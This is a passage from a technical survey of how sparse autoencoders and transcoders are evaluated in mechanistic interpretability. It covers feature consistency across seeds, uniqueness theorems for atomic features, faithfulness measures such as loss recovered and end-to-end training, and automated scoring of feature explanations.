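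Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, dispute that such instability is unavoidable. They measure agreement with a score called PW-MCC (pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient). For two dictionaries with n features each, it is:

PW-MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)| over matched pairs

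Here aᵢ is a decoder direction from one dictionary and a′ⱼ is its partner from the other. Each feature has exactly one partner, and an algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The best pairing matches the two copies of (1, 0), with a similarity of 1, and the remaining two directions, with a similarity of 0.8, so the score is the average, 0.9.

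Song and colleagues trained seven kinds of autoencoder on two models, with 16,384 features for Pythia-160M and 65,536 for Gemma-2-2B. These are the scores for the five kinds already described here:

| Autoencoder | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Matryoshka (with BatchTopK) | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU, trained with an L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

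A score of 0.82 and an overlap of 30% aren't directly comparable. The score is an average similarity, so it could mean that all pairs are fairly similar or that most are nearly identical and the rest unrelated. On Pythia-160M, about 83% of the TopK pairs had a similarity above 0.58. The two studies do disagree about which type of autoencoder depends more on the seed. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries did, while Song and colleagues found that those trained with an L1 penalty did. The studies used different models, widths and settings, and no experiment has isolated the cause.

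Song and colleagues chose these settings to give the highest PW-MCC for each type of autoencoder on Pythia-160M. For TopK this was 20 active features per input, the lowest number they tried. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK scored highest with 80, well below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour for that model. Choosing L0 for stability therefore gives a different value from choosing it with the test based on overlapping decoder directions. On artificial data, Song and colleagues confirmed that too few active features do more harm than too many. They warn that when a high score comes with poor reconstruction, every run may be missing the same atoms.

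Agreement between seeds isn't enough to show that a dictionary is good. Principal component analysis has no random start, so two runs on the same data give the same directions and an agreement score of 1. But those directions poorly describe a model with more atoms than dimensions.

Features can be right even when agreement between runs is low. In another artificial dataset, Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 features to recover 80 atoms. Its match with the true atoms was 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. With twice as many features as atoms, each run had spare features and used them differently. When they gave an autoencoder 80 features for 800 atoms, both figures were low, at 0.75 and 0.60.

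In real dictionaries, stability depends strongly on how common a feature is. Among the TopK features for Pythia-160M, the rarest group, active on fewer than 2.4 tokens in a million, had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most common group. A researcher who kept only stable features would therefore lose many rare ones. Song and colleagues point out that these could include features for minority groups and less widely used languages.

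Features with similar directions usually had similar meanings. The researchers had GPT-4.1 describe both features in a matched pair and rate how alike the descriptions were from 1 to 10. Pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, and those below 0.11 scored 1.7. The researchers sampled only 20 pairs in each range, and two features with similar descriptions may still affect the model differently.

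Song and colleagues also cite a theorem that explains why two runs might agree. It applies to two dictionaries of n features that both rebuild the data exactly with k active features and satisfy the spark condition. If the data contain a particular set of k × C(n, k)² codes, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n, the dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their features. With 16,384 features and k = 20, the set has more than 10¹³⁰ codes, far more than the 500 million tokens used to train the autoencoders. The condition is sufficient, so agreement may need far less data, but the theorem can't guarantee the scores in the table.

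### When only one dictionary is possible

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the most direct case that atoms exist. They assume that the model has M atoms and that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K of them, each with a positive strength. They also assume that the atoms' directions are distinct enough that a code with K active atoms can be recovered from the activation.

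Under this assumption, they prove that any dictionary that also rebuilds every activation exactly and has sufficiently distinct directions needs at least K active features on some input. If it has M features and never uses more than K on any input, it is the original dictionary with its features in a different order. If it has fewer than M features, it needs at least 2K active features on some input.

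Part of the proof concerns any K atoms that occur together at many different strengths. Their activations fill a K-dimensional space, which the rival dictionary must cover with a limited number of feature groups. One group must therefore cover the whole space, which takes at least K features. If the rival also has M features and uses K at a time, each group of K atoms spans the same space as a group of K rival features. Two groups that have just one atom in common overlap only along that atom's direction, so the rival must have a feature in that direction too. Repeating this for every atom recovers the whole dictionary.

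An informal example shows why combined features are a poor choice. Someone looks out of a window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree" for the pair. This takes one word instead of two, both in the vocabulary and in each description. But to describe a tree without a sidewalk, they need a second word, such as "nosidewalk", and must say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". With separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", the vocabulary would be no larger, and they could just say "tree".

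The argument works only because trees sometimes occur without sidewalks. The theorem requires much more than this, because every combination of K atoms must occur, at strengths varied enough to fill the space. The earlier absorption example doesn't meet this requirement, because the general and specific atoms always had the same strength when they occurred together. Real text also lacks many combinations, because some concepts imply others and many topics almost never appear together.

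### Which atoms a narrow dictionary should find

No one knows M for a real model, and most dictionaries are probably too narrow to hold every atom. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a further result, which they call the recovery principle. It says that a narrow dictionary should contain the most common atoms and that wider ones should keep them while adding rarer ones. An atom is sure to be recovered if:

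pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and m is the width of the dictionary. T(m) is the sum of pᵢ over all atoms except the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. An atom must therefore be common compared with everything the dictionary has no room for.

The result holds only if the dictionary allows the right number of active features (K), its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and no atom is active every time another one is.

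This guarantee covers only a small part of a dictionary. Suppose an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common atom is a hundredth as common as the first. The number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered then grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width. A dictionary with 131,072 features is 32 times as wide as one with 4,096, but it is guaranteed to recover fewer than six times as many atoms. Peng and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the atoms in simulations, and they think a stronger theorem is possible.

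They also extend the principle to hierarchies in which each family has a parent atom and two children, and the parent is always active together with exactly one child. When the parent and child vary in strength separately, their activations fill a plane, which takes two features to cover. Two children give two planes that meet along the parent's direction, so three features can cover both only if one lies along that direction. A wide enough dictionary should then have one feature that is active for the whole family and one for each child.

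The theorem guarantees when the features are active but leaves the children's directions uncertain, because a dictionary can subtract some of the parent's direction from a child and compensate by activating the parent more strongly. The theorem is consistent with Dorrell's result that an L1 penalty removes nested pairs of features. Dorrell's condition follows from a penalty on total activation, while the recovery principle limits how many features are active and assumes that the limit is right.

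### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that features will survive changes of width and training data. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, which search systems use to compare texts. They computed about 90 million of these lists for each model and trained TopK dictionaries at nine widths, from 512 to 131,072. They allowed more active features per input in the wider dictionaries, from 32 at the narrow end to 128 at the two largest widths.

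They called a direction persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. About 70% of the directions at width 4,096 passed. For three widths, they also trained a second Gemini dictionary with a different seed:

| Width | Matched under another seed (Gemini) | Persistent in all larger dictionaries (Gemini) | Persistent in all larger dictionaries (Nemotron) |
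|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

At width 32,768, only slightly more than half of the directions reappeared when only the seed changed. Agreement was far better in the narrower dictionaries, which may partly explain why Paulo and Belrose, who used about 131,000 features, found so little overlap. The lower agreement in wider dictionaries also fits the recovery principle, since a wide dictionary contains many features for rare things. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in about 80% to 92% of comparisons.

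However, common features have more training examples, so training may settle them more precisely whether or not they match anything basic in the model. The theory predicts the link between frequency and stability, but the link isn't proof of atoms, because a simpler account in which rare features are just noisier would predict it too.

Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text. One was the full set, and the other four came from dividing most of it in half in two ways: datasets built from Wikipedia against the rest, and a random division of the datasets. Between 26% and 59% of dictionary directions matched across pairs of collections. For principal components, the match was never above 15%, with a median of 1%. Some pairs shared text because the full set contains the other four, but the gap is still large. It shows that principal components depend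 heavily on the training data, even though they agree perfectly between runs on the same data.

Agreement between the two embedding models was lower. Because the models' activations have different dimensions, the researchers compared features by when they were active instead of by their directions. Of the 131,072 features in the largest dictionaries, about 11,000 matched with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 with at least 0.5. The shared features included ones for mechanical bearings, comments in source code and species of milkvetch, a flowering plant.

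### How much the threshold and L0 matter

The cut-off of 0.7 affects all these percentages. Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so roughly half of each one's squared length is perpendicular to the other. In the absorption example, the specific feature pointed along (1, 1), halfway between the general and specific atoms. Its similarity with each atom is 0.71, so it would count as a match for either. A matched feature may therefore be a mixture of atoms.

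The main concern with the 0.7 threshold is that it accepts partial agreement. Chance matches are less of a concern, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions almost never reach 0.7. Peng and colleagues addressed one form of partial agreement by counting only pairs in which neither feature had any other match above 0.7. Agreement across training data then fell only slightly, to between 25% and 57%. When they compared activations instead of directions, the share of persistent features at width 4,096 fell to 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. No single threshold suits every model. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 to separate novel from familiar features in GPT-2, but found that 0.4 worked better for Gemma-2-2B.

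The number of active features turned out to matter more than the theory's emphasis on width suggests. Peng and colleagues had predicted that a general feature could disappear as dictionaries grow and return when they are wide enough. They looked for this with the first letters of words. For each width, they picked the Gemini feature that best detected words starting with "a", then measured the share of words it caught for several two-letter beginnings:

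| Width | Active features per input | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general feature covers all four groups at width 512, misses most of three of them at 2,048 and covers them all again at 131,072. The researchers explain this by describing learned features as molecules made of atoms. A family might have atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". With room for one feature, a dictionary mixes all three atoms into a general pet feature. With room for two, it makes one feature for pet plus dog and another for pet plus cat, so no feature is active for both animals. With room for three, it can have a separate feature for each atom.

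But the widest dictionary in the table also had four times as many active features. When Peng and colleagues retrained narrower dictionaries (widths 512, 4,096 and 32,768, but not 2,048) and allowed them 128 active features too, the dip disappeared. This suggests that splitting came mainly from allowing too few active features, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a low L0 produces mixed features. It also weakens the test as evidence that width alone brings general features back.

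Raising the limit to 128 active features lowered persistence at width 4,096 from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron. A setting that keeps a general feature intact can therefore make the dictionary less stable overall.

The molecular account could also explain the Einstein example. The GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues decomposed had 49,152 features but only about 42 active on each input. If 42 was too few, its features would be molecules, and a meta-SAE would find parts in them. A dictionary with a higher L0 might then contain the parts as separate features. Peng and colleagues make a similar prediction about Anthropic's large dictionaries, in which features for places in San Francisco point in similar directions. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment at several values of L0 would test this explanation.

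Two gaps remain between the theory and the dictionaries that most researchers use. First, the theorems assume that each activation is exactly a sum of at most K atoms, but real dictionaries always leave some error. In simulations, the results held despite moderate mistakes in the number of active features, but the simulated data were still exactly sparse. Second, the tests used only embedding models. An embedding summarises a finished text, whereas an activation in the middle of a language model also holds information that later layers use to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues call the residual stream the natural next place to test the theory.

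### When a model uses both a whole and its parts

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq objects to the assumption that an activation is a single sum over all the features a model uses. His objection would apply even if those tests gave perfect results. A model may represent an elephant through its attributes, such as being large and grey, and also treat "elephant" as a concept in its own right. A single sum that included both the attributes and the concept would count the same thing twice.

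Suppose "large" has the direction (1, 0), "grey" has the direction (0, 1), and the activation for an elephant is (1, 1). One later part of the model uses the first number, which indicates whether something is large. Another computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 for the elephant and 0 for something that is only large or only grey. The model therefore uses three properties: large, grey and elephant.

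A dictionary can rebuild (1, 1) from "large" and "grey", or from a single "elephant" feature along (1, 1). If all three features are active at full strength, the sum is (2, 2), twice what it should be. Setting each to one half gives the right sum, but then none of the three has the value the model uses. Training for sparsity would favor "elephant" alone, and the active features would then not show that the animal is large or grey. The same choice arises for each animal when many animals share a smaller set of attributes.

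The difficulty is smaller if "elephant" has its own direction in addition to those of its attributes. A dictionary could then list "large", "grey" and a third feature for the remainder, and their sum would be correct. The third feature would correctly be active for elephants, but its direction would be only part of what the model adds for an elephant.

The uniqueness theorem doesn't remove the problem, because it concerns the most compact way to write activations as a sum. If "large" and "grey" vary enough to count as atoms, "elephant" is a combination of them, even though a later part of the model responds specifically to "elephant". An exact and perfectly stable dictionary could still leave out "elephant", since neither reconstruction nor stability depends on what later layers do with the activation.

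## Faithfulness to the model's computation

Reconstruction error counts every direction in an activation equally, but the model's later layers may depend heavily on some directions and not at all on others. A dictionary can therefore rebuild most of an activation and still lose the part that determines the output. Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, and different measures can favour different features.

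### Three targets

| Target | What researchers compare | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The activation | The activation x and its reconstruction x̂ | ‖x − x̂‖² |
| The model's output | The next-token probabilities p from the original model and q after x̂ replaces x | Sum of p ln(p/q) over all tokens |
| One layer's computation | The layer's output f(x) and the dictionary's prediction g(x) | ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² |

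Researchers average each error over many inputs. They often divide the error for the activation by the activation's variance, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained.

The error for the output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. A common alternative is the increase in the model's cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(probability of the actual next token). The loss does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among other tokens. Researchers disagree about whether a dictionary should also preserve this division, since some of it may be noise.

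Suppose an activation varies independently along two directions, A and B, and a dictionary has room for only one feature. Direction A has variance 4 and no effect on the output. Direction B has variance 1, and the output is three times its value. The feature can take negative as well as positive values, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Feature kept | Reconstruction error | Variance explained | Squared error in the output |
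|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 80% | 9 |
| B | 4 | 20% | 0 |

Training on reconstruction error selects A, while training on the output selects B. But the output does not fully determine the feature, because adding B plus any amount of A would produce the same output as adding B alone.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

Many studies report the increase in loss as a share of the damage from removing the activation altogether:

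loss recovered = 1 − (L_dict − L_orig) / (L_ablated − L_orig)

Here L_orig is the original model's loss, L_dict is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_ablated is the loss with the activation ablated, usually by setting it to zero. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction doesn't increase the loss, and a score of 0 means that it is no better than the ablation. Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead, and if this increases the loss less than zeroing does, the same dictionary gets a lower score.

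In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss from 3.139 to 3.284. The table below scores that result in four ways, using two illustrative baselines: a loss of 10.8, which a model would get by assigning equal probability to each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and a loss of 6, which stands for a milder ablation.

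| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Increase in loss | 0.145 |
| Loss recovered, baseline of 10.8 | 98.1% |
| Loss recovered, baseline of 6 | 94.9% |
| 2 − L_dict / L_orig | 95.4% |

The last formula comes from a blog post, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), which warns against comparing it with loss recovered because the formula has no ablation baseline.

The increase in loss also depends on where researchers insert the dictionary. Replacing an attention layer's output with the dictionary's reconstruction usually raises the loss only a little, while replacing the residual stream raises it most. But zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model removes nearly everything the model has computed about the text, so almost any reasonable reconstruction scores well against that baseline.

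### Damage measured in training compute

Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, argues that these scores hide severe damage. He proposes measuring this damage by how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. By his estimate, a typical SAE at one layer of the residual stream reduced a model to the level of one trained with a tenth to a hundredth of the compute, or less. The best result he knew of was a tenth, for an SAE with 16 million features that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained on OpenAI's GPT-4 and described in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*.

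The two scales diverge because further reductions in loss take much more compute. Suppose that, for some model, ten times as much training compute lowers the loss by 0.3. An SAE that raises the loss by 0.3 cancels the benefit of 90% of the compute. If ablation would raise the loss by 8, the same SAE has a loss recovered of about 96%. The same increase also matters more in a better model, so Bushnaq considers a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. He thinks KL divergence has a similar problem, because a large model could lose most of its internal mechanisms and still predict common tokens roughly correctly.

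Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 study, largely agreed. He supported measuring the damage in compute and thought that loss recovered with a zero baseline was misleadingly high. But he also wanted to measure whether researchers can give necessary and sufficient conditions for each feature to activate. Neel Nanda, who led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also accepted the basic point. He noted that converting loss to compute is difficult because it needs a reliable curve of loss against compute, and said he usually reported the change in loss. He guessed that SAEs could be useful despite a large loss in equivalent compute, and preferred to judge them by their value in later tasks.

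The compute figure is better than loss recovered for judging whether a dictionary accounts for most of what a model can do. But it doesn't show which abilities the model loses when it runs on the dictionary's reconstruction, and a dictionary that misses many abilities could still have a good feature for the one being studied. Even a perfect score would not be enough, because copying the model's original activations would also score perfectly without helping anyone understand them.

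### Training on the output

If the aim is to preserve the output, researchers can train for it directly. Braun and colleagues did this with end-to-end SAEs. They put the reconstruction into the model, ran the remaining layers and adjusted the SAE to reduce the KL divergence, without changing the model itself. They compared three losses:

- ordinary: ‖x − x̂‖² + sparsity penalty
- end-to-end: KL divergence + sparsity penalty
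- end-to-end with later layers: KL divergence + sparsity penalty + reconstruction error at the later layers

The last version guards against an SAE that gets the right output in the wrong way, for instance by triggering a mechanism in a later layer that the model wouldn't normally use on that input. All three dictionaries had 46,080 features at the start of training. For layer 6 of GPT-2 small, these were the results at similar levels of damage:

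| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

SAEs trained end-to-end needed far fewer active features than ordinary SAEs for the same increase in the model's loss. With the same average number of active features (L0), both end-to-end versions raised the loss less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did. Doubling the ordinary SAE's training data or widening it by two-thirds didn't noticeably close the gap. Braun and colleagues concluded that ordinary SAEs use part of their capacity to represent patterns in the data that matter little to the model's predictions.

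Features in the ordinary dictionary were more similar to their nearest neighbours than those in the purely end-to-end dictionary were, by 0.166 on average. This suggests that end-to-end training reduced feature splitting, although similar directions can have different meanings. In automated tests, features from the version with later layers were at least as easy to interpret as ordinary ones.

Purely end-to-end training produced reconstructions that led to very different activations in later layers, even though the final output was similar. Its features also changed substantially with the random seed, while those of the other two versions were much more stable. Many sets of features can apparently produce nearly the same output, as the example with A and B suggests. The extra term for later layers brought errors in the later activations close to those of the ordinary SAE and kept most of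 the gains in sparsity. The version with this term is therefore better evidence than the purely end-to-end one that an output-based objective can find features the model uses.

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training, which discouraged wider use. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) introduced a faster method. It trains SAEs on reconstruction error as usual, then adds KL divergence to the loss for only the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the increase in the language model's loss from inserting the SAE by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, the method matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features, but did worse with 20.

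Karvonen also tried smaller corrections, and found that adjusting the SAE with only a rank-2 matrix gave more than half the benefit of fine-tuning the whole SAE. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) instead adjusts the language model to suit a finished SAE. Karvonen found that combining such methods helped little more, so they probably correct the same error.

These results complicate Braun and colleagues' conclusion. If a rank-2 correction removes much of the damage, the cause may largely be a simple error shared by many features rather than a poor choice of features. On SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, Karvonen's fine-tuning improved some scores and lowered others. But fine-tuning starts from features already selected using reconstruction error, so it can't show which features would result from training on the output from the start.

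### Predicting what a layer computes

A transcoder is a dictionary trained to imitate a computation, usually that of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately and contains the neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) gave the first detailed evaluation in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Their transcoder has almost the same equations as an SAE, but x is the MLP's input and the decoder's result, g(x), predicts the MLP's output. The training loss is ‖MLP(x) − g(x)‖² plus an L1 penalty.

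A transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which describes what the MLP layer responds to, and a decoder direction, which describes what the layer adds to the residual stream in response. An SAE feature at the MLP's output only describes something present there, so a researcher would have to trace it back through many neurons to find out how the MLP produced it. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that a transcoder makes the MLP's hidden computation sparse but leaves its input and output dense.

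This makes it easier to trace how features affect one another. The direct contribution of one transcoder feature to a feature in a later layer, before the later feature's ReLU, is:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction)

If the dot product is 0.5, the earlier feature contributes 2 when its activation is 4, and 0.5 when its activation is 1. The dot product is the same for every input, whereas with SAEs on either side of an MLP, the connection depends on the input. An experiment on one sentence might then show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same. The transcoder's fixed connection still applies to the model only as far as the transcoder is faithful.

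Transcoders don't always preserve the output better than SAEs. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared them on Pythia-160M. They also tested skip transcoders, which add a linear map from the layer's input to its output:

| Active features | SAE: increase in loss | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
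| 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |

The skip transcoder did best in both cases, and it also beat the SAE on larger models. But its linear map performs part of the computation without using any features, so a low loss is a less reliable measure of how much of the layer the features explain.

### Tests of whether transcoders find the right features

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) compared SAEs and transcoders on a language model with known features. They trained a small model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active at once, so each MLP output is exactly a sum of at most 8 known vectors. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, both with the correct width and number of active features.

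The transcoder recovered the true output vectors better than the SAE, even though the data have exactly the structure the SAE assumes. The average cosine similarity between a true output vector and the closest learned one was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also did better with other numbers of active features, with BatchTopK and with Matryoshka training. The researchers think an SAE can rebuild the output from convenient directions that the model doesn't use, while a transcoder must also learn which inputs lead to which outputs.

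Even the better method recovered the vectors only roughly (0.709). The test also treats the model's neurons as its true features, and covers only one layer of a five-layer model with a small set of concepts. It gives good evidence that the layer's input helps identify features, but weak evidence about how well transcoders work on large models.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a case in which two targets give opposite rankings. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the most active neurons in an MLP and trained a linear map to correct its output. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but left much more of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. Adding further terms to the correction improved reconstruction but not KL divergence. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems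 to matter little for the model's predictions. However, they trained the linear map partly on KL divergence, and Karvonen's results show how much a small correction of that kind can help. A fair comparison would give transcoders the same correction.

A stricter test of whether a transcoder reproduces a layer's computation is to compare their Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. If the transcoder reproduces the computation, its Jacobian should resemble the layer's. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.3. A transcoder can thus predict a layer's outputs on ordinary text but poorly predict how those outputs would change if the input were slightly different.

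Errors can also build up when researchers replace several layers at once, as they often do to trace a whole computation. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image model kept nearly its original accuracy when transcoders replaced its late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features also help predict the outputs of all later MLPs, had much the same problem. Results on narrower tasks can look better. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same most likely token as the original 98.7% of the time, though that measure ignores changes to the other tokens' probabilities.

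### Whether activations alone can reveal the model's features

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue that better reconstruction will not solve the underlying problem. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Methods that study each layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations. As in Bushnaq's elephant example, the model's features depend on what later layers do, which the activations alone may not reveal.

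A small version of one of their examples shows how this can happen. Two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the next layer reads only their sum, which is |x|. The activation is (x, 0) when x is positive and (0, −x) when it is negative. An ordinary SAE can reconstruct every activation exactly with one feature per neuron, and at most one feature is active at a time. But the model doesn't use the two features separately, so a dictionary needs only one feature, with value |x|, to preserve the output.

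In the original example, ten neurons approximate x², and only one of the ten dimensions affects later computation. A large model might compute thousands of such functions with overlapping groups of neurons. The unused directions would still be active on related inputs, so their features could look meaningful to a person examining them.

Activations can also contain patterns from the data that the model never uses. Suppose all inputs lie on a complicated curve in a plane, but the model treats the two coordinates as unrelated. A sparse dictionary will still have features for segments of the curve. Or the model might represent a curve with 100 directions, placed most densely where its later computations need precision, while an SAE divides the same curve into 500 segments. The SAE could describe the curve more accurately than the model does and still be wrong about how the model represents it.

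Several replies accept these examples but dispute how much follows from them. One reply is that researchers can test a feature by changing it and observing the output. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that this gives some evidence, but point out that a direction merely close to one the model uses could also pass this test.

Another reply is that a dictionary can be useful even if it doesn't divide concepts as the model does. If it has features for "red square" and "red circle" where the model uses "red", a researcher can add up their effects. This is a reasonable defence of dictionaries as translations for human readers. Bushnaq answered that the same defence applies to the model's neurons, which also preserve all the information. In his view, working out from later computations how the pieces fit together is what a dictionary is supposed to do.

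The argument is weaker against methods that use information from more than one place in the model. In the x² example, a commenter found the right direction by analysing gradients, which measure how the output responds to changes in the activation. End-to-end SAEs and transcoders also use such information, and Chughtai and Bushnaq regard them as progress. But the argument still applies to these methods in some cases. If an MLP only rotates the plane that contains the curve, a transcoder will still learn features for segments of the curve, because it needs them to predict the rotated points sparsely.

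Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add that a transcoder replaces a layer with functions of a different form, which makes it hard to predict how the layer will behave on unfamiliar data. They look for components in the model's weights instead. A commenter on the earlier essay objected that questions about safety can't be answered from the weights alone, because the same weights may be harmless on one kind of input and dangerous on another.

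Chughtai and Bushnaq concede that their examples don't prove activation-based methods must fail. How often such cases arise in large models is an empirical question. They also warn that a feature without a clear causal link to the model's behaviour could mislead the people who rely on it, even for a limited purpose such as monitoring.

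## Scoring how well people can understand a feature

A dictionary could preserve everything a model computes and still not help people understand the model, if they can't tell what its features respond to. Researchers usually test whether a feature is understandable by checking whether a short description of it can be used to predict when it will be active. Language models now write most of the descriptions and make most of the predictions, an approach called automated interpretability.

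### From examples to an explanation

OpenAI researchers introduced the method in 2023 to describe neurons, and others soon applied it to dictionaries. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open version that can describe a million features for about $200. They ran two models over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded when each feature was active. For each feature, they showed another language model 40 passages of 32 tokens that had activated it. The prompt marked the active tokens and gave how strongly the feature activated on each, and the model wrote a short explanation of what they had in common. A language model acting as judge then used the explanation, without seeing the activations, to predict how the feature would behave on other passages.

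One feature was active in "want to quickly circle back", "were forced to retreat" and a sentence about the term "regression". Its explanation described prepositions and verbs of directional movement that often indicate a return or reversal.

The choice of passages affects the explanation. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest examples, the explanations were concise and specific but missed many weaker cases. When they sampled from all levels of activation, the explanations covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be useful. A researcher who tests explanations only on the strongest examples will not notice when they are too narrow.

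Some features don't get a fair explanation because they activate too rarely. In dictionaries with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never activated in the 10 million tokens, and another 15% activated no more than 200 times. Passages of 32 tokens are also too short to explain features that depend on a longer context.

### Simulation, detection and ranking

Researchers can ask the judge for different kinds of prediction:

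| Score | What the judge predicts | Result | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The feature's strength on every token | Correlation with the true strengths | 0 |
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the feature | Accuracy, with equal numbers of active and inactive passages | 50% |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens in a passage are the active ones | Accuracy, with equal numbers of right and wrong markings | 50% |
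| Ranking | The order of three passages by strength | Share of questions with the exact order | 17% |

Suppose the feature for returns and reversals has strengths of 0, 0, 2, 0 and 8 on the five words "They were forced to retreat". If the judge predicts 10 for "retreat" and 0 for the rest, the correlation is 0.97. If it predicts 10 for "were" instead, the correlation is −0.32. A detection test would count both predictions as correct, because in both the judge predicts that the passage activates the feature. Detection therefore tests whether an explanation identifies the right kind of passage, while simulation also tests whether it identifies the right words. The interpretability scores that Cunningham and colleagues published for their first five features were simulation scores, which is why one could be negative.

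Detection is much cheaper than simulation because the judge gives one answer per passage. With 100 passages per feature and Llama 70B as the judge, Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features would cost $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 with a shortcut that many commercial models don't allow, and $18,700 without it.

They also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted passages, on a scale from 1 to 4. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The two cheaper scores, fuzzing and detection, therefore correlate with people's ratings about as well as simulation does. People rated the explanations but didn't try to predict activations from them, so the comparison doesn't show how well a person could use an explanation.

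Simulation is also biased towards broad explanations, because researchers usually run it mainly on passages where the feature is active. Gao and colleagues gave the example of a feature that responds to "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scores well because it fits every passage where the feature is active, but it also fits many where the feature is inactive.

### What a test sample can miss

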